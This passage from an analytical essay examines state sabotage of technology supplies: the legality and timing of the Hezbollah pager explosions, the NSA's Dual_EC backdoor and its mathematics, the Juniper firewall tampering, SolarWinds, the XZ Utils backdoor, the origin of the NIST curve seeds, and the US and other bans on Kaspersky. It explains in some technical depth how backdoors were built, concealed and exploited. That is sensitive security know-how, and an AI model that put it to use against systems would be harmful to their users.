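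It is harder to say whether the attack was indiscriminate. The laws of war require attackers to aim at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions to limit it. Lama Fakih of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), argued that the attackers could not direct each device at a specific military target because nobody could reliably know where it was. Amnesty added that the attackers could not have known whether only fighters had received the devices.

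Cohen and Shany think the attackers needed only a good-faith professional judgment that almost everyone holding a pager was a legitimate target. They compare civilian holders to the misses of a missile that misses its target 5 to 10% of the time. With 5,000 pagers, that rate would mean 250 to 500 civilians carrying explosives. They think an attack with that error rate could still be lawful, given how badly it damaged Hezbollah's communications and command.

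Their argument depends on who had the pagers. A UN official told the Security Council that Hezbollah members were the main users, according to the United Nations' *Urgently Calling for Ceasefire, Senior Officials, Speakers Warn Security Council*. But Hezbollah also has political and welfare branches, and the Post reported that both fighters and support personnel received pagers. The American manual allows attacks on anyone who belongs to an armed group engaged in hostilities, while the Red Cross's guidance limits this to members with a continuous combat role. A Hezbollah clerk could therefore be a lawful target under the American rule but a protected civilian under the Red Cross's.

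Cohen and Shany also wrote that they knew of no reports of harm to people who weren't holding a pager. The Post had reported that the radios killed and maimed bystanders. Cohen and Shany accept that nobody can reach a firm conclusion without more facts, and Israel probably has the most important ones, including its estimate of who was carrying the devices.

### The pressure to strike before discovery

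Most senior Israeli politicians first heard about the pagers on 12 September 2024, when Netanyahu met his intelligence advisers. According to the Post, Mossad warned that the worsening crisis in southern Lebanon raised the risk that Hezbollah would find the explosives. Senior army officers feared that setting them off would start a full-scale war. Netanyahu approved the attack while the pagers could still do the most damage, and they exploded on 17 September.

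Critics argued that fear of losing a secret weapon is not a lawful reason to use force. Cohen and Shany replied that the timing didn't matter because the attack was the first step in a larger campaign against an enemy that had fired more than 8,000 rockets. The Post's account only partly fits this argument. When the pagers exploded, Israeli leaders were still arguing about whether to kill Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and the attack's success persuaded them that they could break the group. The imminent loss of the weapon may have helped determine when the war escalated.

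A listening operation faces less of this pressure. Israel would have kept five years of intelligence if Hezbollah had discovered the eavesdropping in 2020, but would have got almost nothing from the pagers if Hezbollah had discovered the explosives in them in August 2024.

Suppose Hezbollah has a 5% chance of finding the explosives in any month. The chance that they stay hidden for a year is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

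Waiting one month makes sense only if the attack would then be worth at least 5.3% more, because 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053. If a crisis raises the monthly risk from 5% to 30%, the attack would have to become 43% more valuable. Even a false rumour that the other side has become suspicious can therefore push a government towards using the weapon when nothing else about the conflict has changed.

ANOM became more useful the longer it ran. The FBI had catalogued more than 20 million messages by mid-May 2021, and the final total was over 27 million, so perhaps a quarter of them came in the last few weeks. The police had some reason to fear discovery, because their targets could have fled before the coordinated arrests, but the stored messages would still have been available as evidence.

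The FBI also had reasons to reveal the operation. Prosecutors could not use the messages in court without eventually explaining their source, and Cheviron wrote that one aim was to "shake the confidence in this entire industry". Crypto AG's owners, who had neither reason to reveal their operation, kept listening for decades.

Israel had been able to listen through the radios or detonate them since 2015, and for nine years it valued them more for listening. Once the pagers exploded, Hezbollah would check the rest of its equipment, so Israel set off the radios the next day and lost whatever it had been hearing through them.

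## Backdoors in software and standards: Dual_EC, Juniper, SolarWinds and XZ

A government that gets its own design into a technical standard doesn't need front companies like Israel's, which had to build a product and get it to one customer. Honest companies will build the design into their own products and sell them to everyone. The NSA got Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption, into a standard in 2006.

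### The secret number behind Dual_EC

Encryption software needs random numbers, mainly for keys. A computer gathers a little true randomness and uses a pseudorandom number generator to produce a much longer sequence from it. The generator keeps an internal number, its state, and uses it to calculate both its output and its next state. Some of the output is public. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, for example, the two sides exchange random numbers that anyone on the network can read, then use further random numbers as secrets. An eavesdropper who could work out the state from the public numbers could then calculate the secret ones.

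Dual_EC calculates with an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it together. A computer can multiply a point by a 256-bit number almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to get back from the result to the number. The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. If s is the current state and x( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point, then

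output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP).

An outsider who sees the output can't work out s. But for any two such points there is some number d for which

P = dQ.

In words, adding d copies of Q together gives P. Anyone who knows d can take the point sQ, which the output gives away, and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, which lets the attacker calculate all later output. For example, if d were 5 and the state were 3, the output would reveal 3Q. Without knowing that the state was 3, the attacker could multiply 3Q by 5 to get 15Q, which equals 3P because P = 5Q.

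The generator omits 16 of the 256 bits of each coordinate from its output, so the attacker has 65,536 candidates to try. About half of them don't match any point on the curve, and a few more bytes of output are enough to identify the correct one among the rest.

Whoever chooses the points can know d by picking it first and multiplying, but someone given only P and Q can't find it. Anyone who discovered the shortened keys in older ciphers could exploit them, whereas Dual_EC's backdoor is useless without d, even to someone who fully understands it. The NSA calls this kind of weakness NOBUS, for "nobody but us".

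### How the standard spread

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST, the American standards agency, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". The backdoor requires that private key. Johnson added that Q could have been generated in another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the emails, which became public in 2014.

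According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST let users generate their own points but advised against it, and products that used them could not get the certification that government buyers required.

By January 2005, two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian company, had worked out the Dual_EC backdoor and applied for a patent covering ways to use it and ways to avoid it. The US patent office asked the Defense Department whether to keep the application secret, and the department said no. The full explanation went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

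In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, publicly warned that the generator could contain a backdoor in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number, and 32 bytes of output were then enough to identify the generator's state every time. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, since they did not know whether the designer had the secret number for the original Q. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and it kept the standard.

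Dual_EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and researchers had shown in 2006 that its output was measurably biased. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it. But RSA Security, a leading American encryption company, had made it the default in BSAFE, a software library that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. RSA denied that it had ever made a contract with the intention of weakening its products. The evidence for the payment is press reporting, though anyone with the software could confirm the default.

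By then Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked a large collection of the agency's documents. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In one memo, the agency called the effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". The newspaper didn't name Dual_EC, but it described a 2006 standard with a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007, a description that fits only Dual_EC. NIST advised against using the generator that month. In *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, responded to the warning with "Better late than never." RSA then told customers to stop using Dual_EC, its own default, and NIST dropped the generator in 2014.

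Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014, saying the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to touch something so ugly and slow. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the state in practice, and that nobody had done it. A team that included Bernstein had described doing so in a paper posted the month before. After installing its own points, the team needed under three seconds on a 16-processor cluster to break a connection made with one version of BSAFE, about an hour for another version, and up to three hours for Microsoft's library.

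George's account also doesn't explain the payment to RSA or Extended Random, a 2008 proposal to make secure connections reveal longer public random numbers. An NSA employee co-wrote it with Defense Department funding. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a phrase cryptographers don't normally use. For someone exploiting Dual_EC, the change would have cut the work per connection from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Extended Random never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option.

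Green warns in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that backdoor cases almost never produce absolute proof, because some innocent or coincidental explanation always more or less fits. For Dual_EC, the mathematics is certain, and NIST's emails show that the NSA supplied the points. Nobody outside the agency has ever seen d, so the claim that the NSA kept it is an inference, though a strong one.

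### The intruder in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, a Californian company, sold NetScreen firewalls, which controlled access to a network and ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections between offices or from employees at home. Banks, telephone companies and the Pentagon used the firewalls. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system.

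Juniper later told congressional investigators that it had added Dual_EC "at the request of a customer" but refused to name the customer, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees who identified the customer as the Defense Department. They said that the department had tied some future contracts to Dual_EC, and that Juniper's engineers already knew about the suspected backdoor.

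The company took two precautions. It used its own point Q instead of the NSA's, and it passed Dual_EC's output through a second, trusted generator so that nobody outside would see the raw numbers. The second precaution never worked. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the program from dozens of firmware versions. The second generator ran in a loop that was supposed to stop once a counter passed 31, but just before the loop, another part of the program used the same counter and left it at 32. The loop therefore never ran, and the firewall sent out raw Dual_EC output.

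The same 2008 release lengthened a public random number in the VPN's opening exchange from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes to recover the state, so the old length would have been safe. Juniper also began preparing these public numbers in advance, so the firewall usually generated them before the secret ones. This let an attacker who recorded a single connection decrypt it. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Together they look suspiciously convenient, but the researchers had only the finished software and could not find out why anyone had made them. Even experts who knew there was probably a bug in the loop missed it at first, and so did the laboratory that certified the product.

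In 2012 someone broke into Juniper. Bloomberg reports that the intruders stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then came back and altered it on the server where Juniper prepared new versions. They replaced Juniper's Q with a point of their own and changed the expected answer in a self-test so that the test still passed. From August or September 2012, Juniper delivered the altered software to its customers. The intruders presumably knew the secret number behind their point, and could use it to read VPN traffic they intercepted anywhere on the internet.

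Juniper noticed a break-in that year but took it for ordinary theft of trade secrets. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, it assured customers that its firewalls were safe because they used its own point and a second generator. By then the intruders had replaced the point with their own, and the second generator had not run for five years.

Juniper found the change in an internal code review and announced it on 17 December 2015, more than three years after it first shipped. It also found a hidden master password, disguised as debugging code, that gave full control of a firewall. Checkoway and colleagues date the password to April 2013 at the latest, while Bloomberg's sources put it in 2014. To confirm how the VPN attack worked, the researchers bought a firewall, installed a point for which they knew the secret number, and decrypted their own test connections.

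Juniper said at the time that it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, according to Fortune (2015). That is weak reassurance, because decrypting a recorded conversation leaves no trace on the firewall, and Juniper warned that customers could not tell whether it had happened. Juniper's first repair restored the old Q. The company removed Dual_EC altogether in 2016, after press coverage of the researchers' results.

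Bloomberg, citing two people close to the investigation and an internal document, reported that the intruders were APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper told Congress only that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible. The American government has published no assessment, and China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC, but later said it couldn't find the report.

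### Whether only the builder can use a backdoor

The designers of a NOBUS backdoor hope that nobody else will ever get the key. As far as anyone knows, nobody obtained the NSA's key in the Juniper case. The intruders didn't need to compute or steal it, because they could replace the Dual_EC constant in Juniper's code with one whose key they held.

One reply is that anyone who can rewrite a company's source code can plant a backdoor, even without an existing one to take over. Juniper made a version of this argument to Congress when it said that Dual_EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Green, who researched the Juniper case, told CyberScoop that Juniper's statement was technically true, since the intruders had not used Dual_EC to get in, but that it obscured what they did once inside.

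The master password supports Juniper's argument up to a point, because it shows that the same product could be given a backdoor without Dual_EC. But the password was much easier to detect. An intruder had to connect to the firewall to use it, which left a log entry unless he deleted it, and anyone reading the code could in principle have spotted it. The altered Q only replaced one string of random-looking digits with another, and no test of the output could tell the two apart. To build the same capability into a product without Dual_EC, an attacker would have had to rewrite several parts of the program and hope no reviewer questioned the changes. Dual_EC was not how the intruders got in, but it gave them something to steal that was more valuable than the password and harder to detect.

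The builder of a backdoor can also lose its own access this way. If the NSA knew the number behind Juniper's original Q, which nobody has shown, it could no longer read traffic from firewalls running the 2012 software. In 1976, the NSA noticed when a Crypto AG engineer repaired Syria's voice encryptors, because the traffic became unreadable. If it suffered a similar loss in 2012, it should have realized that something had happened at Juniper, whose customers included the American military.

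Altering equipment in transit is slow manual work, but it avoids this risk because the NSA's interdiction teams change only the boxes addressed to a target. The agency also had implants that were very hard to find. Crypto Museum describes one, FIREWALK, that fits inside an ordinary network socket, can't be found by looking at the socket, and sends out data by radio. A leaked document from 2011 shows that British intelligence, with the NSA's knowledge, had also developed secret methods of breaking into at least 13 models of NetScreen firewall.

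### SolarWinds

Russian intelligence officers reached far more organisations in 2020 by compromising updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. They had been inside the company's network since at least September 2019. When SolarWinds built a new version of Orion, a program the intruders had installed swapped in one altered file and then restored the original, so an engineer who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the update. A digital signature shows who issued a program, but not whether the issuer's own computers were compromised.

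About 18,000 customers installed the altered versions, which SolarWinds began distributing in March 2020. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, who ignored most of the customers it reached. By Bloomberg's count, they got into nine federal agencies and at least 100 companies, using both the backdoor and other methods. Less than 1% of the customers who installed the backdoor therefore faced a human intruder, which left few people in a position to notice anything.

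One of those few was FireEye, a security company. In late 2020 its staff saw that someone had registered a new phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. They called the employee, who said the phone wasn't his. Their investigation led to the Orion update, and FireEye made the finding public on 13 December, about nine months after the first delivery. Like Juniper in 2012, the Justice Department had a clue but no reason to suspect its supplier's software. It had seen odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and asked SolarWinds about it, but nobody found the cause.

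In April 2021 the American government formally said, with high confidence, that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, was behind the SolarWinds attack. Russia denied it. Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind the American statement, but no government has formally blamed anyone for the Juniper backdoor.

### XZ Utils

The attacker in the XZ case was given access to the software rather than breaking in. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a joint maintainer with the power to publish new versions.

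On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like damaged test samples, and the instruction that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where most reviewers would look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ. On those systems, the backdoor let only someone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in, so this was also a NOBUS design.

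Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian, a popular form of Linux, when he noticed that failed remote logins were using too much processor time. The logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered odd error messages from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to XZ, and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had been out for 34 days and had reached mostly test and fast-moving versions of Linux. In a few more months it would probably have spread to the stable versions that run a large share of the world's servers.

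Freund could inspect the program because its code was open, which customers of Juniper and SolarWinds could not easily have done. But he was not looking for a backdoor, and a better programmer might have avoided the half-second delay. Nobody knows who Jia Tan was. Many researchers suspect a state because the work was patient, unpaid and lasted more than two years, but no government has accused another, and a small group of criminals could have done it.

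### The seeds that turned out to be timestamps

Dual_EC made people look again at the NSA's other contributions to standards. The most important were the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which help secure much of the web and on which Dual_EC runs. Each curve depends on a constant, calculated by putting a 20-byte seed through a one-way function. This prevented the NSA from choosing a weak curve and working back to a seed, but it could have tried different seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining how it chose them.

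The best available explanation came from people who had known Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds. They said he had made them from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced on 16 October that one of the company's AI models had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number function started from the computer's clock, not from a sentence.

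Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, rewrote the procedure and got the published seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the starting time for P-256, the most widely used curve, as 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The function produced 1,841 other candidates before the one that became the standard. A search of this size would not produce a matching 20-byte number by accident, so the explanation is almost certainly correct.

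It also limits what the NSA could have done. Suppose the agency had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed. It would have had

2 × 365 × 86,400 × 16 ≈ 1 billion

choices, or about 2³⁰. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange had described a way to plant a hypothetical weakness that needed 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times more. Valsorda considers that possibility completely ruled out.

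The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda mentions a bug as one possibility but found no explanation that fits well. His count of 16 seeds already allows for the gap. He points out that few specialists were seriously worried before. Koblitz and Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than 15 years. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, nevertheless thinks the suspicion was reasonable, given what the agency did with Dual_EC.

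The NSA could not clear Dual_EC's Q of suspicion in the same way. If Johnson's email was right, the agency made Q from a random private key, so a truthful explanation of Q's origin would have revealed that key, which opens the backdoor.

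## Kaspersky antivirus: banning a supplier without public proof

Kaspersky, a Moscow company that sells antivirus software around the world, has also struggled to clear itself of suspicion. The United States began removing its products from government computers in 2017 and later banned their sale, without publishing evidence that anyone had misused them. American officials argued that they did not have to show misuse, because the software had the access a spy would want and Russian law could force the company to cooperate.

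### Why a spy would want an antivirus program

An antivirus program reads every file on a computer, since any of them could contain malicious software (malware). It runs with very high privileges so that malware can't easily switch it off. It recognises threats using signatures, which are descriptions of known malware that the manufacturer constantly updates. It can also send suspicious files to the manufacturer for analysis.

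Someone who controlled such a program could use it to spy with almost no changes. A signature that matched the words "top secret" would make it search for secret documents, and the upload function would send them back. An update could also install malware on the computer.

Kaspersky acknowledges in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* that its software, like its competitors', can see any file on a protected computer. It says one group of employees writes signatures and another approves them. Outside researchers also regularly analyze the released signatures, so the company believes someone would already have found an improper one.

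But a proper signature can also be useful to a spy. In 2014 Kaspersky was hunting for malware from the Equation Group, hackers whom many people link to the NSA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*. A signature for that malware protects its victims, but it also triggers alerts on the computers of the people who write the malware.

### The archive from Maryland

In October 2017 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that an NSA contractor had put highly classified material on his home computer, which ran Kaspersky's software. According to the report, Russian hackers targeted the computer after the software detected the files, and the theft took place in 2015.

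Days later, The New York Times, also citing anonymous sources, reported how the Americans had found out. Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use its software to search computers around the world for the codenames of American intelligence programmes. Israel then warned the NSA.

Kaspersky searched its records and found one case that seemed to match. Between 11 September and 17 November 2014, its software detected Equation malware on a computer with an internet address in the Baltimore area. The owner was using a home version with automatic upload of new malware switched on, according to Kaspersky's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident*. The program flagged 37 files. One was a compressed archive, so the program uploaded everything inside, including what looked like the malware's source code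 and four Word documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it kept only the malware files.

The company's account therefore confirms an important part of the allegation, that apparently classified American documents ended up on its systems. Deleting another country's secrets was sensible, but it also removed the best evidence, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone made a copy first.

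Kaspersky offered another explanation for the theft. On 4 October 2014 the computer's owner installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, and he must have turned off the antivirus to run it. The company counted 121 alerts for other malware on the machine over two months. Someone could have stolen the files without Kaspersky's help, but this would not explain what the Israelis reportedly saw.

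Kaspersky suggested that the reported searches for secret files were a misunderstanding. In 2015 one of its analysts wrote a signature to detect a spying program that looked for file names containing words such as "secret" and "pass". An intruder watching the analyst's screen might have thought that Kaspersky was looking for secrets. This could explain a report of searches for the word "secret", but not a report of searches for American codenames.

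Kaspersky told customers that it had found only one compromise of its own network, by the Duqu 2.0 spyware, which it had reported in 2015. If that was the Israeli operation, as the press reports imply, there is good evidence that the Israelis got into the network but no public evidence of what they saw there.

In December 2017 Nghia Pho, an NSA developer from a Baltimore suburb, pleaded guilty to keeping classified material at home. The New York Times identified him as the person in the story. The charge did not cover whether anyone had stolen the material.

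Israel has never published what its officers saw. The United States has not publicly shown that Russia obtained the files, or that it used Kaspersky's software to find them. Even if the press reports are right, it is unclear whether the company cooperated, a single employee did, or Russian intelligence had hacked the company as the Israelis had.

### The directive and the statute

The American government acted before these reports appeared. In May 2017 a senator asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. That September the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to start removing the company's products within 90 days. The law allowed such orders against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so the department did not have to prove a breach.

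DHS gave three reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and antivirus software had broad access to the computers it ran on. According to a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the danger was that Russia could exploit this access "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". By this reasoning, the software could be a risk even if the company was honest, because Russia might use it without the company's consent. Kaspersky denied having inappropriate ties to any government and said the surveillance laws in question applied to telecommunications companies, not to its own business.

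In December 2017 Congress went further and barred the whole federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services from October 2018. The company sued over both measures. In its complaint against the statute, Kaspersky (2018) pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

The complaint called the statute a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The American constitution forbids such laws. The courts therefore had to decide whether the ban was a punishment, not whether Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence. A district court dismissed both suits in May 2018, and the appeals court upheld the dismissals in November.

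In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeals court weighed the ban's burden on the company against its purpose of protecting federal computers. It held that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences", and that a "not insignificant probability" of a very harmful intrusion was enough to make the ban a reasonable precaution. Kaspersky had suggested milder options, such as a ban with an expiry date or permission to sell if it left Russia, but the court said these would either protect the government less or hardly lighten the company's burden.

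The courts dismissed Kaspersky's suit against the DHS directive for lack of standing, without examining the evidence behind the directive. The statute covered more products and more agencies than the directive did, so cancelling the directive would not have helped Kaspersky.

The reasoning makes sense for a customer choosing a supplier. If an agency can replace its antivirus program for $1 million and a compromise would cost it $100 million, replacing the program is worthwhile when the chance of a compromise is above 1%. A 1% chance of guilt would not justify sending someone to prison, but a company has no right to a particular customer. Tatel stressed that everyone else remained free to buy Kaspersky's products.

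### The 2024 ban on sales

In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) prohibited new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September. It also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's code, because their users might not know it was there. Training and purely informational services remained legal. According to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*, people who kept using the software would face no penalty but did so at their own risk.

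The department first argued that Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction. The company's founder and majority owner lived in Russia, a Russian company held the rights to the software, and much of the development took place there. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. This is hard to reconcile with the impression it had given in 2017, though its statement then concerned particular surveillance laws.

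The department said such an order would let Russia use the software to collect sensitive data or plant malware. Russia could also have the company withhold new signatures from chosen customers, which would leave them open to attack. Kaspersky could even help Russian hackers without changing its code, by telling them which computers ran which programs and where the weaknesses were.

The public document gives no example of Kaspersky's software being misused in any of these ways. It says the department relied on unclassified government information, public sources and the company's answers. The detailed response to Kaspersky's arguments is in an appendix that the department kept confidential because it contained business information. The department considered the software's effectiveness against viruses irrelevant because the question was whether Russia could use it to harm the United States.

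Nixon Peabody's *Final determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024) reports that on the same days, the government sanctioned twelve senior executives and added parts of the company to a trade blacklist for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. The government alleged actual cooperation in the blacklisting but did not publish its evidence.

Shortly before the deadline for updates, Kaspersky removed its program from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's product, in its place. Kaspersky had told customers by email that it was transferring them, but many were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. It had a good reason to switch them, because they would have had little protection without updates. But a hostile antivirus manufacturer could use the same power to install harmful software.

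### Germany changes its mind

In October 2017 the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said it had no evidence of misconduct by Kaspersky and no plans to warn against its products. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it recommended replacing them. The BSI argued that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks itself, be forced to do so, or be used in them without its knowledge, but it did not say it had discovered any misuse.

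Kaspersky called the warning political and went to court. The law allowed such a warning only if there were signs of danger from a "security gap", which normally means a fault in a product. In April 2022 a higher administrative court in Münster held that antivirus programs have such gaps because of the way they work, and let the warning stand. On that reading, the case for warning about an antivirus program depends on whether people can trust its manufacturer.

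Other authorities reached different conclusions from the same public evidence. The European Parliament described Kaspersky's software as malicious in 2018, but the European Commission said in 2019 that it had no evidence of any problem. Australia banned the software from government systems in February 2025. In June 2026 Ukraine expanded its list of prohibited software and network equipment from 40 entries to 416, according to *Держспецзв’язку розширила перелік забороненого програмного забезпечення та мережевого обладнання* (Сизов, 2026). The additions included Kaspersky and another Russian antivirus program, Dr.Web. Officials compiled the list largely from sanctions decisions and did not have to show that each program was dangerous.

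Kaspersky is still expanding elsewhere. That same month it was negotiating with manufacturers in India and Saudi Arabia about producing hardware for its software, according to CNews' *«Касперский» запускает производство на новых континентах* (2026). The same access may look like a smaller risk to a government that gets on well with Russia or has more to fear from American spying.

### What the standard catches and whom it condemns

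A big advantage of judging a supplier by its capabilities and its government is that nobody has to catch the supplier doing anything. Proof can come far too late, as it did for Crypto AG's customers. A government may also leave its access unused until a war, so a clean record is weak evidence of what would happen then.

But a supplier's nationality does not reveal hidden control. Crypto AG was Swiss, Hezbollah's pagers carried a Taiwanese brand, and SolarWinds was American. Starks (2026) reports in *Phone-hacking company that won U.S. security agency contracts hid Russian ownership* that in September 2026 the Justice Department charged leaders of Oxygen Forensics, a phone-hacking company, with hiding its Russian ownership to win millions of dollars in US government contracts. The charges allege fraud, not spying, but a government can't apply a rule about Russian owners if it doesn't know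 who owns the supplier.

The standard also treats honest and dishonest companies alike, since any antivirus company in Moscow has the same access and the same government. Foreign governments could apply the argument to American suppliers too, because American law can compel some companies to help with surveillance of foreigners. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how the buyer expects the supplier's government to behave. The public evidence of hostile behaviour by Russia, including the SolarWinds operation, is a good reason to keep Kaspersky off federal computers, but a weaker reason to stop a private customer with few secrets from buying the program.

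Leaving Russia may not protect a supplier from a ban either. Acronis, a Swiss company whose founders studied in Moscow, makes backup and security software. It left Russia in early 2022 and was later acquired by a Swedish buyer, according to CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло* (2026). In September 2025 the US director of national intelligence still ordered intelligence agencies to remove its products. The order was the first of its kind and gave no findings or reasons, as Mayer Brown's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG* (2025) notes.

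DHS issued its own order against Acronis for civilian agencies on 31 July 2026 and published it on 30 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and 180 days to remove the products, so the first deadline had passed before the public saw the order. DHS did explain its decision publicly, and its reasons included the software's privileged access to customers' systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*. *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials had examined the company under several administrations. They may have good evidence that they cannot publish. But broad access is normal for backup software, so that alone doesn't explain why they singled out Acronis.

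### Whether Kaspersky could have answered the concern

Kaspersky offered to show its source code to American experts, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident*. It later opened centres where governments and customers could inspect the code, an approach Britain had already tried with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. It also moved the processing of many customers' data, including threat data from North America, to Switzerland.

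A code review could find a backdoor in the main program, though reviewers can miss one. They would also have to check that the program on customers' computers was built from the code they had read. SolarWinds customers received a compromised program even though the stored source code was clean. A review also does not cover later signature updates, which can determine which files the antivirus program uploads.

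Keeping the data in Switzerland makes it harder for Russia to seize the servers or intercept traffic to them, but it does not help if employees in Moscow can log in. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Kaspersky's proposals would still give staff in Russia that access, and that the company's leaders could change its internal data rules whenever they liked. Neither Swiss servers nor a code review would stop Kaspersky from withholding an update.

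Kaspersky announced in September 2026 that it had passed another independent SOC 2 audit, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» прошла независимый аудит SOC 2* (2026). These audits test whether a company's security controls worked over a set period. Passing one is useful evidence that a company guards against carelessness and rogue employees, but it can't show what the company would do if it later received a secret government order.

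A stronger remedy would have been to let an independent body outside Russia check and release every update, and to cut off all access from Moscow. The checks would have delayed protection against new malware. The body would have needed experts who could recognise an improper signature, and another source of signatures if Moscow stopped sending them. Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and staffing, but the department said they would do little unless the company also cut those operations off from its foreign ones. Because the detailed exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how close the two sides came to an arrangement that might have worked.

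## What exposure does: distrust and home-made replacements

The governments that banned Kaspersky paid for replacements without knowing whether the software had ever harmed them. A victim that discovers real sabotage may face the same expense on top of the damage, because it no longer knows which of its other equipment to trust. Gus Weiss counted on this added expense when he argued that doctoring Soviet imports would succeed even if the KGB found out. Testing his argument means finding victims that spent more or accepted worse equipment because of an exposure, rather than because of sanctions or a wish to help local industry.

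### How a little suspicion changes a purchase

Suppose a ministry can buy foreign cipher machines or pay $5 million more for home-made ones. It thinks that compromised machines would cost it $200 million in lost secrets, and that there is a 2% chance the foreign ones are compromised. The expected loss is

0.02 × $200 million = $4 million,

so it buys abroad. Then a newspaper reports rumours about the manufacturer, and the ministry raises its estimate to 3%. The expected loss is now $6 million, and the home-made machines look cheaper. The choice switches at 2.5%, which is $5 million divided by $200 million.

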